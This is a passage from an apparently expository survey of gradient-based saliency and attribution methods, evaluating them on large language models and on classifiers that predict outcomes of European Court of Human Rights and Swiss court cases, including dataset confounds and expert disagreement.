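| Total | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Gradient × input for the "yes" logit ranks the instruction first and gives "released" a positive score. Using the difference between the two logits instead gives the instruction a score of zero and shows that "released" favours "no". The difference is better for a lawyer who wants to know why the model answered "yes" rather than "no", but it leaves out the instruction's role in making the model answer with a label at all. Because "Yes" and "yes" are usually different tokens, one can add up the probabilities of all the variants of each label and differentiate the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums.

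When the answer is longer, there are more choices about which tokens to compute scores for. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, and most of the terms may have little to do with the classification. In "The Court found no violation", the model decides the classification at "no". The word "violation" looks like the label, but once the model has written "no", "violation" is almost certain to follow whatever the facts were, so scores for it would explain very little.

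### The rest of the prompt competes for credit

A prompt can also contain labelled examples and markers that separate the user's text from the model's, and all of these tokens get scores. If most of the examples are labelled "yes", they may push the answer towards "yes" regardless of what happened to the applicant, and a heat-map of only the applicant's account would not show this. With integrated gradients, one can choose a reference input that blanks out only the account. The scores then add up to the effect of the account, given the rest of the prompt.

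Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested how well scores pick out the relevant part of a long prompt. They hid a sentence, such as one giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin", in a long, irrelevant passage and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they computed scores for the answer and measured the share that went to the system instruction, the hidden sentence and the question. They tested seven methods, including the gradient norm and gradient × input. The table gives the percentage that went to the irrelevant passage instead. AT2, a linear method based on attention, did best of the existing methods in these six settings.

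| Model and prompt length | Equal score for every token | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, 1,000 tokens | 92.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 4,000 tokens | 98.1 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B, 1,000 tokens | 91.8 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 78.2 |
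| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 14B, 10,000 tokens | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.0 |

Irrelevant text receives a larger share of the total score in longer prompts, but the column for equal scores shows that most of the growth comes from there being more irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misattribution gets worse with length. With the gradient norm on Mistral, however, the scores were about as poor at telling relevant from irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens as at 1,000. A relevant token scored on average 1.4 times as much as the average token at 1,000 tokens and 1.6 times as much at 10,000.

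Relevant tokens can also rank highest yet receive only a small share of the total score. Suppose 72 relevant tokens in a prompt of 10,000 each score 20 times as much as any irrelevant one. A heat-map would pick them out perfectly, but the irrelevant tokens would still receive 87% of the total. A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that gradient rankings are better than the shares imply. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3 14B still answered 79.6% of the questions correctly when tokens were scored by gradient norm, against 45.5% when all tokens had equal scores. With 95% gone, the figures were 10.1% and 0%, while AT2 reached 36.2%. The gradient ranking was therefore informative but poor at finding the few tokens that mattered most.

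Their own method learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely. It gave the relevant parts 15% to 45% of the credit. It also penalises spreading credit over many tokens, which helps on a measure that counts every small score in the passage as an error. The measure also can't distinguish the hidden sentence from the question, so a method that gave credit only to the question would get a perfect score.

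Gradient scores were even less selective when answers were several tokens long. For LLaMA-2 at 1,000 tokens, the relevant parts' share of the total gradient-norm score fell from 11.5% to 8.4%. Their share would have been 7.5% if all scores were equal.

### Soft removal

Ordinary removal tests take out a fixed number of words. Newer tests use each word's score, which must lie between 0 and 1, as a probability, and remove words by replacing their embeddings with zeros. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the kept words preserve the model's predictions for the next token. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability and measures how far the predictions move. Both compare the result with the effect of replacing every word's embedding with zeros.

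Huang and Chan found that these tests can rate a method higher because its scores are larger. Suppose method A gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and method B gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words identically, but the sufficiency test keeps 1.5 words on average for A and only 1.07 for B, so A will usually look better. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores did better on this test than either gradient method. They kept an average of 80 words and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 19 words and 0.086 for gradient × input, and 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

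Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average equals a set target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

At a target of 0.5, A's scores stay the same and B's become their square roots, so the two methods get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

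After the correction, all three gradient scores beat random ones on sufficiency, on every dataset and with both models. Averaged over five datasets, they scored 0.500 to 0.504 with Llama, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.458 to 0.467 with Mistral, compared with 0.365. The differences between the three are too small to recommend one. Comprehensiveness on the three classification tasks was less favourable:

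| Model and dataset | Random | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, film reviews | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Llama, film sentences | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| Llama, yes/no questions | 1.888 | 2.221 | 2.195 | 2.153 |
| Mistral, film reviews | 0.420 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.442 |
| Mistral, film sentences | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.435 |
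| Mistral, yes/no questions | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.491 | 0.474 |

Random scores beat all three gradient scores in half of these settings. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, they also had a higher average over the five datasets than gradient × input and integrated gradients. Huang and Chan add that most methods beat random scores only at targets above about 0.5. This is discouraging for people who use heat-maps to find a few important words.

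The values near 2 mean that zeroing some of the words moved the predictions further than zeroing all of them. This suggests that the test still measures the model's confusion at unfamiliar input, a weakness Huang and Chan acknowledge. These values also distort the averages. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness with the smaller Llama, but it ranks fourth when the yes/no questions are excluded. They also chose the number of network layers the method uses, separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on the same measures.

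### Attention can compensate for a missing word

Large language models have an internal source of redundancy that affects gradients directly. In an attention layer, each position collects information from the tokens before it. The network computes an attention score for each of these tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. If one score falls, the other weights rise. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call the result attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

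Suppose the weights are 0.49 for "detained", 0.49 for "custody" and 0.02 for "Tuesday", and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.98. Blocking attention to "detained" shifts most of its weight to "custody", and the output falls only to 0.96. Blocking both words lowers it to 0. The slope behaves like the single change. If s_j is the weight of token j and g_j is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, the slope with respect to the attention score a_j is

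$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

For "detained" this is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1, or about 0.01. The terms for "detained" and "custody" cancel because the two words contribute the same information. Here the same either-word model arises inside the network.

The result concerns attention scores. A word's own gradient need not vanish, because the word's embedding also affects the value that attention copies. In the example, the slope along that route for "detained" is still 0.49.

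Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every text they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per text on average, depending on the model and dataset. They searched the most influential 1% of attention weights for cases where several tokens made nearly equal contributions. In these cases, blocking the two largest scores together had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately. The overall importance of self-repair is hard to judge from these counts, because even small models of this kind compute more than a million attention weights for a 100-token text.

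Their remedy changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the attention weights to imitate changing several scores at once, holds the scaling factor of the normalisation layers constant, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Without the halving, gradients count such products twice, as the plain gradient did for "detained" and "unlawfully" in the both-words model. The combined method usually beat gradient × input and integrated gradients on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For scores on words, double counting seems to have been a bigger problem than self-repair. Leaving out the correction for self-repair changed comprehensiveness by no more than 0.07 in 28 of 30 settings, whereas leaving out the halving lowered it by 0.09 to 0.63.

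Edin and colleagues also ask whether a gradient should estimate the joint effect at all. As with the either-word model, the answer depends on whether we are asking about one word or about a fact that several words convey.

### Reasoning between the facts and the answer

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the answer may then depend on the facts mostly through this text. Suppose the account of a case has two sentences, F1 about detention without review and F2 about the applicant's home town, and the model writes a reasoning step R before answering "yes". The saliency scores for R, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.8 on F1 and 0.2 on F2. The scores for the answer are 0.7 on R, 0.1 on F1 and 0.2 on F2. A heat-map of the answer's scores on the account alone would colour the home town more strongly than the detention, because it would leave out the answer's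 dependence on F1 through R.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit for R back to its sources, so F1 gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 and F2 gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34. Their method scores every generated sentence against all the earlier text, using integrated gradients or any other base method. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and sums the results. A classifier that answers in a single token has no intermediate steps, so the method reduces to the base method.

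The rescaling simplifies the calculation, but it means that a reasoning step the model would have written about any case still passes a full unit of credit to the text before it. Setting negative scores to zero removes facts that counted against the answer, and errors in the base scores carry over from step to step. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence and do not claim that it represents the model's internal computation.

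Tests of the graph method used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and deleted sentences from the prompt, highest-scoring first. The tasks were arithmetic problems, questions that need several facts, and repeating facts from a list. Compared with scoring the prompt directly, the graph improved results with the 8-billion-parameter models by an average of 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other two tasks, and it gave better results in all 80 comparisons. With integrated gradients as the base method, one of the two deletion measures improved by only 3% to 13%. The choice of base method often mattered more than adding the graph. For Llama 8B, scoring sentences by deleting them one at a time, without a graph, gave better results on all three tasks than integrated gradients with a graph.

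The paper's headline gain of 40% comes from another test, on arithmetic problems with added filler sentences. The test measures how many of the original sentences receive roughly equal shares of the credit. Using the graph did not improve integrated gradients on the two 8-billion-parameter models, whose scores went from 0.160 to 0.151 and from 0.582 to 0.580. The test also assumes that the model uses every original sentence about equally, which nobody had checked.

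Anyone running a removal test on such a classifier has to specify what happens to the written reasoning. If they delete the sentence about detention but keep the reasoning, the model can still read about the detention there. If the model writes new reasoning, the test measures the deletion's whole effect, but chance differences in the new text can also change the answer, so the test has to be run several times.

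### Scores as a standard for written explanations

A language model can also write an explanation after it has answered. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) judge such explanations by comparing two sets of attribution scores, one for how parts of the prompt influenced the answer and one for how they influenced the explanation. Their collection covers more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two models, with scores from LIME and a form of integrated gradients. Agreement between the two sets was largely unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

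They then trained the models to prefer explanations with higher agreement, which raised it without lowering accuracy. The improvement carried over to other subject areas, but *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also reports that it did not carry over from one attribution method to another. An explanation that becomes more faithful as measured by LIME may therefore be no more faithful as measured by integrated gradients. A developer who uses the scores as a standard builds their errors into that standard, and training on them may teach the model to match one method's quirks. Some disagreement is harmless, because an explanation contains words that the answer doesn't, and the instruction to explain can strongly influence those words.

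### Who can compute the scores

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights and internal activations. Outsiders who use a closed model through its provider's interface receive only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so the provider can compute gradient-based saliency scores but they can't. Huang and Chan note that their gradient method works only on models with open weights, such as Llama and Mistral.

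Saliency scores from an open model are a poor substitute for those of a closed one, since Ding and Koehn found that scores correlated weakly even between a network and a smaller one trained to imitate it. Users of a closed model can still change the text and see whether the answer changes. If the interface gives no probabilities, they can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

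Even when a model's weights are open, limited hardware can force researchers to analyze a compressed version. Huang and Chan stored the weights of their 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits each to fit it onto a single graphics processor, so their scores describe the compressed model, which may differ slightly from the original. Computing time is less of an obstacle. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient × input took 0.63 seconds per film review and integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for a method that zeroes one token at a time.

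### Older findings at this scale

Removal tests have the best coverage. Edin and colleagues applied them to gradient × input and integrated gradients on six datasets and seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Integrated gradients had the higher comprehensiveness in 26 of the 42 settings and gradient × input in 13. But with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, integrated gradients scored only 0.00 to 0.03 on five of the six datasets, while with the 3-billion version it scored 0.46 to 0.65 on the same five. As before, a result for one network is weak evidence about a closely related one. These results also lack random controls. Basu and Chakraborty's ICE framework and Huang and Chan include them, and in both studies gradient scores often failed to beat chance.

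The hidden-sentence test is the nearest equivalent to the planted markers that the gradient norm reliably found in BERT. It can't confirm or overturn that result, because the hidden sentence is information in the prompt, whereas BERT had learned the marker's meaning in training. The hidden-sentence test also measured a share of the total saliency, while the BERT test looked at the top-ranked tokens. A closer replication would be to fine-tune a large model on marked texts and check whether the markers rank first.

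None of these studies of large models repeated the randomisation checks. Replacing the layers' weights with random numbers is easy enough when the weights are open. Shuffling the training labels has no direct counterpart, because a prompted classifier was never trained on labelled cases. One could shuffle the labels of the worked examples, but that changes the prompt, not the weights.

Retraining tests are harder to run on a large language model. Removing "detained" from its training data would mean repeating its pretraining, which hardly anyone outside the largest laboratories could do. Fine-tuning the model on court cases with the word removed is feasible, but this produces a classifier that may use the facts quite differently from the prompted model the lawyer is using.

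## What have saliency scores shown about classifiers of court cases?

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Before it considers the substance of a complaint, it checks whether the complaint is admissible. If an applicant applies too late, or hasn't first used the remedies available in that state, the Court rejects the application without deciding whether the state breached the Convention.

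The public dataset from *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* contains the facts sections of about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases, each labelled as a violation or a non-violation. Its training set has 3,551 cases labelled as violations and 3,549 labelled as non-violations. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that 2,608 of the non-violations were inadmissible cases. A recount in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) also found violations that keyword matching had missed because of how the Court worded its conclusion. By that count, the training set has only 652 genuine non-violations, less than a fifth of the cases with that label.

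The inadmissible cases are also formatted differently. Almost all of their facts sections open with the same formulaic sentence, which gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information is in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" occurs in 68% of the non-violation texts but only 17% of the violation texts. (One sentence in the paper links the word to the "positive class", which would normally mean violation, but the paper's counts show the opposite.) The paragraph numbers also indicate the label, because the procedure section in admissible cases takes up the first few numbers. The first number in the facts averages 6.1 for violations and 1.8 for non-violations.

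A rule that predicts "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" occurs, and "violation" otherwise, would be right for 83% of the violations and 68% of the non-violations in the training set. Its accuracy would be about 75%, even though it uses no information about what happened to the applicant.

### Paragraph numbers and "represented"

Santosh and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that reads long texts in blocks of up to 512 tokens and then combines the blocks. It achieved a macro-F1 score of 81.23. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, which combine the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's cases that it finds. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test texts, the same classifier scored 51.16, which is close to guessing. A new classifier trained on texts without paragraph numbers scored 82.67.

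The original classifier therefore depended heavily on the paragraph numbers, although a classifier can predict equally well from the same data without them. Some of the fall in performance may have occurred because the edited texts were unusual. The classifier may also have learned to treat a text without numbers as inadmissible, because a few inadmissible cases are so short that their facts have no paragraph numbers.

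Researchers added the word "represented" to texts from cases that ended in a violation and found that this flipped the predictions of trained networks. They don't report how many texts they tried or how often the label changed. Still, the test provides evidence, without relying on a heat-map, that a word with no bearing on the merits evidently changed some predictions.

In the classifier trained without paragraph numbers, many of the words that integrated gradients scored highest were also strong predictors in much simpler models. Words at the start of sentences also scored highly, and Santosh and colleagues think the network was counting sentences. This is possible, since violation texts average 55 sentences and non-violation texts 35, but they did not test it, for example by splitting long sentences in two without changing the content.

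They could have checked whether integrated gradients ranked the paragraph numbers near the top, but they report no such check. The original classifier demonstrably used these numbers, which made them a known cue in real court cases, much like the markers planted in film reviews.

To find other suspect words, they used small decision trees, which classify a text by making up to three checks in a row on which words it contains. They trained a tree, removed the words it had used, and repeated the process on what was left. One of the paper's authors, a specialist in the Court's case law, then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones. For the violation task, the irrelevant words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these look like parts of the formulaic opening. The trees are trained only on the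 texts and their labels, so they show which cues the data contain, not which ones a particular network uses.

Santosh and colleagues then tried to train the cues out of the network. They added components that try to guess, from the network's internal summary of a text, which state the case is against, how long the text is, and which of the suspect words occur in it. These components learn to guess better during training, while the main network learns to make their guesses worse. The main network minimises

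$$L_{\text{label}} - \sum_k \lambda_k L_k,$$

where L_label is its error in predicting the outcome, L_k is the error in guessing cue k, and λ_k sets how much that cue counts. With all the components in place, macro-F1 was 81.53, about the same as before.

### How well the scores match an expert's choice

Santosh and colleagues tested whether the classifiers now relied mainly on the right passages by comparing integrated-gradients scores with the paragraphs that legal experts had marked. If the expert marked nine of a case's 25 paragraphs, the researchers took the nine highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated the share that the expert had also marked. Nine paragraphs chosen at random would match 36% on average.

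They did this for four tasks. One is the task just described, predicting whether the Court found any violation. The other three use a later dataset, which contains only admissible cases. In the first of these, the classifier predicts which of ten Convention articles the applicant said the state had breached. In the second, it predicts which articles the Court found breached. The third is the same as the second, except that the classifier is also told the allegations. The table gives the overlap in per cent.

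| Task | Random paragraphs | Original classifier | Trained without paragraph numbers | Trained against all the cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, validation cases | 38.67 | 39.04 | 41.81 | 44.42 |
| Any violation, test cases | 28.22 | 29.73 | 31.53 | 34.48 |
| Articles alleged | 36.65 | 39.07 | 41.47 | 44.84 |
| Articles violated | 36.65 | 40.10 | 41.93 | 45.95 |
| Articles violated, allegations known | 36.65 | 41.36 | 41.86 | 44.91 |

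The original classifiers always score less than five points above chance, with standard errors of around three points or more. Even in the best result, 45.95%, about four of the expert's nine paragraphs are among the top nine, compared with just over three for a random choice.

The results improve consistently from left to right, but the five rows are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. The last three rows use the same 50 cases and the same expert's markings, and that expert marked support for the applicants' allegations, not for the Court's findings. Comparisons of the full adversarial training with training without paragraph numbers gave p-values between 0.008 and 0.164.

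To score a paragraph, they added up the squares of its word scores and divided by the square root of the number of words. A paragraph of n words that each score s therefore gets n·s²/√n, or √n·s², so a paragraph four times as long gets twice the score even if its words score the same. If experts tend to mark longer paragraphs, some of the overlap comes from length alone. Squaring also removes the signs, so a paragraph that counts strongly against the prediction ranks as highly as one that supports it equally strongly, except in the allegation task, where they first set negative scores to zero. The paper doesn't name a reference input, although that choice made a large difference when Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients on BERT.

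The specialist who had sorted the words also rated heat-maps of 40 cases, on a scale from −2 to 2, without being told which classifier had produced them. Her average rating for whether the highlighted words were enough to reach the prediction was 0.15 for the classifier trained without paragraph numbers and 0.55 after the adversarial training. For the absence of irrelevant words, the averages were 0.475 and 0.625. Both averages rose, as hoped, but the network was trained to ignore words that this specialist considers irrelevant, so she should rate it more favorably than most people would. The paper doesn't report the direct test, which would have been to insert "represented" again and see whether predictions still flipped.

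### A classifier that has to choose its paragraphs

Instead of scoring the words afterwards, researchers can build the selection into the classifier. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the allegations in a case from a limited number of paragraphs. One part of the network selects paragraphs, and another predicts the allegations from those alone. A penalty during training holds the selection to about 30% of the text. The best version adds a penalty if the selection is no better than a random one of the same size, so the training itself includes a random control.

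On the same 50 expert-marked cases, this version had an overlap of 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for random paragraphs. The margin of 18.5 points is larger than the margin for integrated gradients on the allegation task, which was between 2.4 and 8.2 points depending on how the classifier was trained. This shows that a network's choice of paragraphs can match this expert's considerably better than chance, which makes it harder to attribute all of the low overlap to the expert's personal taste. It doesn't show that the integrated gradients scores were wrong about what their classifier relied on, because the classifiers differ in several respects.

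The selected paragraphs also did reasonably well on removal tests. The F1 score, pooled over all the articles, was 72.8 on full texts, 70.5 on the selected paragraphs and 55.9 on the rest. A random classifier scored 30.8, so the unselected paragraphs still contain a good deal of information about the allegations. The network also mixes information between the paragraphs' representations before it drops any, and Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that some information from the dropped paragraphs probably leaks into the selected ones.

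Looking at individual cases, they found that certain language easily misled the networks. Mentions of health problems or medical examinations led them to select a paragraph as support for a complaint of torture or ill-treatment, and mentions of appeals to higher courts led them to select one for unlawful detention, even without concrete evidence of either. The expert also pointed out that part of what he had marked would often be enough to justify an allegation. A method that finds two of the nine paragraphs he marked may therefore offer a convincing justification and still score low.

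### Integrated gradients on corrected data

Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset from the Court's public database, using cases up to December 2025. They excluded inadmissible cases and those in which the same article was violated in one respect but not in another. This left 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations, so they sampled 1,573 of the violations to balance the two classes in their experiments. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal texts, reached an F1 score of 0.77.

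They then ran removal tests on passages that various methods had extracted. They reversed the sufficiency scale, so higher is better here for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both scores also account for the model's output on a fully masked text. The last two columns give the classifier's F1 score when it sees only the extracted passages, which should be high, and when it sees only the rest of the text, which should be low.

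| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, passages only | F1, passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

ISR tries several scoring methods on each text, including integrated gradients, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the model's output most. MaRC gives every word a weight between 0 and 1, without starting from scores. It adjusts the weights until the highly weighted passages preserve the prediction, the rest of the text no longer supports it, and the selection is short and made up of connected stretches.

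Integrated gradients did no better than random scores. This is the most direct evidence so far about integrated gradients on court cases, but it has limits. The reference input was all zeros, which did badly on BERT in the planted-marker tests. The methods also extracted passages of different lengths, which affects these measures, as Namazov and colleagues acknowledge. For ISR, they combined the word scores into runs of at least five words. If they treated the separate scores the same way, selecting a single important word would have meant selecting at least four of its neighbours too. Neither they nor Santosh and colleagues tested the gradient norm, which found the planted markers in BERT almost every time.

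MaRC's lead is less impressive because its training objective rewards almost exactly what the two measures test. Its passages, like the best of many random word sets in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, may score well partly because the network reacts oddly to masked text. When the classifier saw only these passages, its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.58, so many of its labels must have changed even though MaRC's average sufficiency was the highest in the table.

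The methods ranked differently again when Namazov and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and trained new classifiers (the ROAR test). Attention did best, and ISR beat MaRC. With integrated gradients, performance fell sharply at first, then jumped back up as more words were masked. They suggest that MaRC and ISR do better on the ordinary removal test because these methods choose whole passages rather than individual words. The rebound for integrated gradients might also come from gaps that revealed the label, since the test masked words with positive scores first and left the strongly negative ones in place.

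### What the legal expert saw

In the same study, a legal expert read the facts of ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life, and marked the passages that supported a violation. She knew that the Court had found one. A second expert then read only the selected passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. He did this for the passages from MaRC, from ISR and from the first expert.

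MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases and ISR's in nine. The main complaint was that the passages made no sense, with nouns without verbs, dates without events, and fragments such as "stated that, based". The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. Her selections were shorter in total than MaRC's (3,959 tokens against 5,183), but Namazov and colleagues report that they were far more sufficient.

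Ten cases are too few for a precise failure rate. The expert also did not see passages chosen by integrated gradients alone, so the verdict is not directly about saliency scores. It does show that a good removal score is little evidence of plausibility, since the method with by far the best scores still gave the lawyer mostly unusable text. According to Santosh and colleagues, a small study by Branting and colleagues (2021) likewise found that people did not consider highlights from a case-prediction model useful for making their own predictions.

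A highlight that makes no sense to a reader can still accurately show what a classifier relies on. For *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, the second expert dismissed ISR's 25 fragments as random words. But 14 of the 25 contain a paragraph number, usually with a word or two on either side, as in "agreement . 7 . on", so the corrected dataset evidently still includes these numbers. This classifier, too, may rely on them, or the scores may simply be higher around full stops and the beginnings of sentences. Removing the numbers and running the classifier again would help decide between these explanations, as it did for the older dataset, but Namazov and colleagues don't report doing this.

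### Why a heat-map and an expert may disagree

The fragments from *Malayevy* illustrate why it is generally hard to interpret a disagreement between a heat-map and an expert. The heat-map may correctly show that the model relies on words a lawyer would ignore. It may also be wrong, with the model actually relying on the passages the lawyer chose. Or another lawyer might have chosen different passages.

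There is good evidence for the last possibility. For *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human-rights law to mark the relevant words in 40 cases, separately for each article the applicant invoked, which gave 76 pairs of markings. The specialists' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest value was 0.56, and three pairs were below zero.

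To get a feel for this number, take a text of average length, 2,764 words, in which one expert marks 485 words and the other 373, which are also the averages. Chance alone would produce about 65 words in common. A kappa of 0.24 corresponds to about 150, or two-fifths of the shorter selection. (This ignores the fact that the study did not count very common words such as "the".)

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to missing legal context. The right to a fair trial, for example, has several parts, but the experts were told only that the applicant had invoked the article. They also didn't know which allegation was the main one. In other cases, the law allowed more than one line of argument. The experts worked with individual words, where agreement is harder to reach than with paragraphs, so the low kappa can't be compared directly with the percentages for integrated gradients.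 Xu and colleagues also found limited agreement between the experts and the classifiers they tested, but the experts disagreed so much that a model that matched one of them perfectly would have matched the other poorly.

Disagreement among experts is only part of the explanation. The classifier that lost 30 points without paragraph numbers was certainly relying on something that no expert would mark. Namazov and colleagues also found that removing the words selected by integrated gradients had no more effect than removing random words, which suggests that the method can miss what a court classifier relies on.

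When an expert and a heat-map pick out different passages in a case, deleting each set can show whether the classifier relies on different text from the expert or the heat-map is wrong. Suppose the expert marks paragraphs 7 to 9 and the heat-map highlights paragraphs 2 to 4. If deleting 2 to 4 lowers the probability of a violation from 0.90 to 0.50 and deleting 7 to 9 lowers it only to 0.88, the classifier is using text the expert considers unimportant, and the heat-map correctly highlights it. If the effects are reversed, the heat-map is wrong and the classifier is closer to the expert's view than the heat-map suggested. If neither deletion has much effect, the same information may be available elsewhere in the text, or the classifier may be using something like the text's length. Namazov and colleagues could have made this comparison, but they report removal results only for the passages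 the methods selected, not for those the first expert marked.

### Swiss judgments and the name of a court

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) directly measured the effect of deleting sentences instead of using gradients. Its classifiers predict whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court approves or dismisses an appeal. Legal experts marked sentences in 108 cases as supporting or opposing the outcome, and the rest counted as neutral. For 74 of these cases, the researchers deleted one to four sentences of the same kind at a time and recorded whether the model's confidence rose or fell.

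A more accurate classifier did not necessarily agree better with the experts. For French cases, the classifier with the highest macro-F1 (71.78) had the lowest F1 for recognising supporting sentences (40.24). A classifier trained on all three languages had a slightly lower macro-F1 (70.82) but a higher F1 for supporting sentences (48.51).

Santosh and colleagues conclude from the low scores overall that the models draw flawed inferences about which facts matter. But the scoring rule is partly responsible for the low scores. It classifies a deletion by the direction in which the model's confidence moves, so a neutral sentence counts as neutral only if deleting it has no effect, which rarely happens. The German data included about 1,240 deletions of supporting sentences and over 11,000 of neutral ones. A classifier that reacted correctly to every supporting and opposing sentence, but drifted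 slightly up or down at random for the neutral ones, would have an F1 score of only about 30% for supporting sentences. The actual German scores ranged from 15% to 27%, so they are much weaker evidence of flawed inferences than they first appear. The experts had also read the Court's full reasoning before they marked the facts, whereas the classifiers saw only the facts.

A second experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. The facts usually name the lower court whose decision is under appeal. The researchers replaced that name with another lower court's and left the rest of the text alone. The name takes up about seven words of a text that averages 350, but swapping it moved the confidence by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the language and the classifier. The swap flipped between 0.1% and 4.9% of the predictions in each direction.

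The effects are small, and most predictions stayed the same. But they establish reliance in the strict sense, because the researchers specified a change, made it, and saw some labels change. The edited texts also read as ordinary text, which avoids the usual objection to deleting or masking words. A heat-map that highlighted the name of a court could have prompted the experiment, but it couldn't have established reliance without it.

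### Causes of a prediction and reasons for a decision

Changing the name of the lower court changed some of these predictions, so the name was one of their causes. It is not a legal reason for dismissing an appeal, because no judge could cite it to support that decision. The word "represented" is another cause that is not a legal reason. Conversely, an applicant's failure to use domestic remedies is a legal reason for rejecting an application, but a classifier that recognises inadmissible cases by their opening sentence can predict the rejection without that information.

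The distinction is harder to draw for more meaningful words. For two of the tasks on the later dataset, the specialist who worked with Santosh and colleagues listed "detained" as irrelevant, along with "hearing" and "investigation". Her test was whether a word could form part of a legal argument by itself. She rejected "religious" because restrictions related to religion can come up under several articles and the word doesn't indicate what any of them requires. By that standard, "detained" isn't a legal reason either, although detention without review is. Another lawyer might well have kept the word. Either way, a score for a single word can't show how the detention came about or what the Convention requires, which is what matters legally.

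Training on the dataset does little to make a classifier use such detail. In the later dataset, 60% of the training cases include a complaint about the right to a fair trial, and the Court found a violation of that right in 85% of them. A classifier that identifies these cases from words like "hearing" and always predicts a violation will be right about most of them. A heat-map that highlights "hearing" would then correctly show what caused the prediction, but a reader could easily think the classifier had found something wrong with the hearing.

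The decision can even affect how the facts are worded. Court staff write the facts section while the case is in progress and don't finalise it until the Court has decided. Santosh and colleagues give the example of a state's duty to protect people, where the text may emphasise the authorities' failures if the Court finds a violation and their efforts if it doesn't. A classifier can learn this difference in emphasis without learning anything about the duty. Its heat-map might then closely match an expert's markings, because the expert and the court staff pick out the same facts. Such a match would be little help in predicting a pending case, because the text with that emphasis doesn't exist yet.

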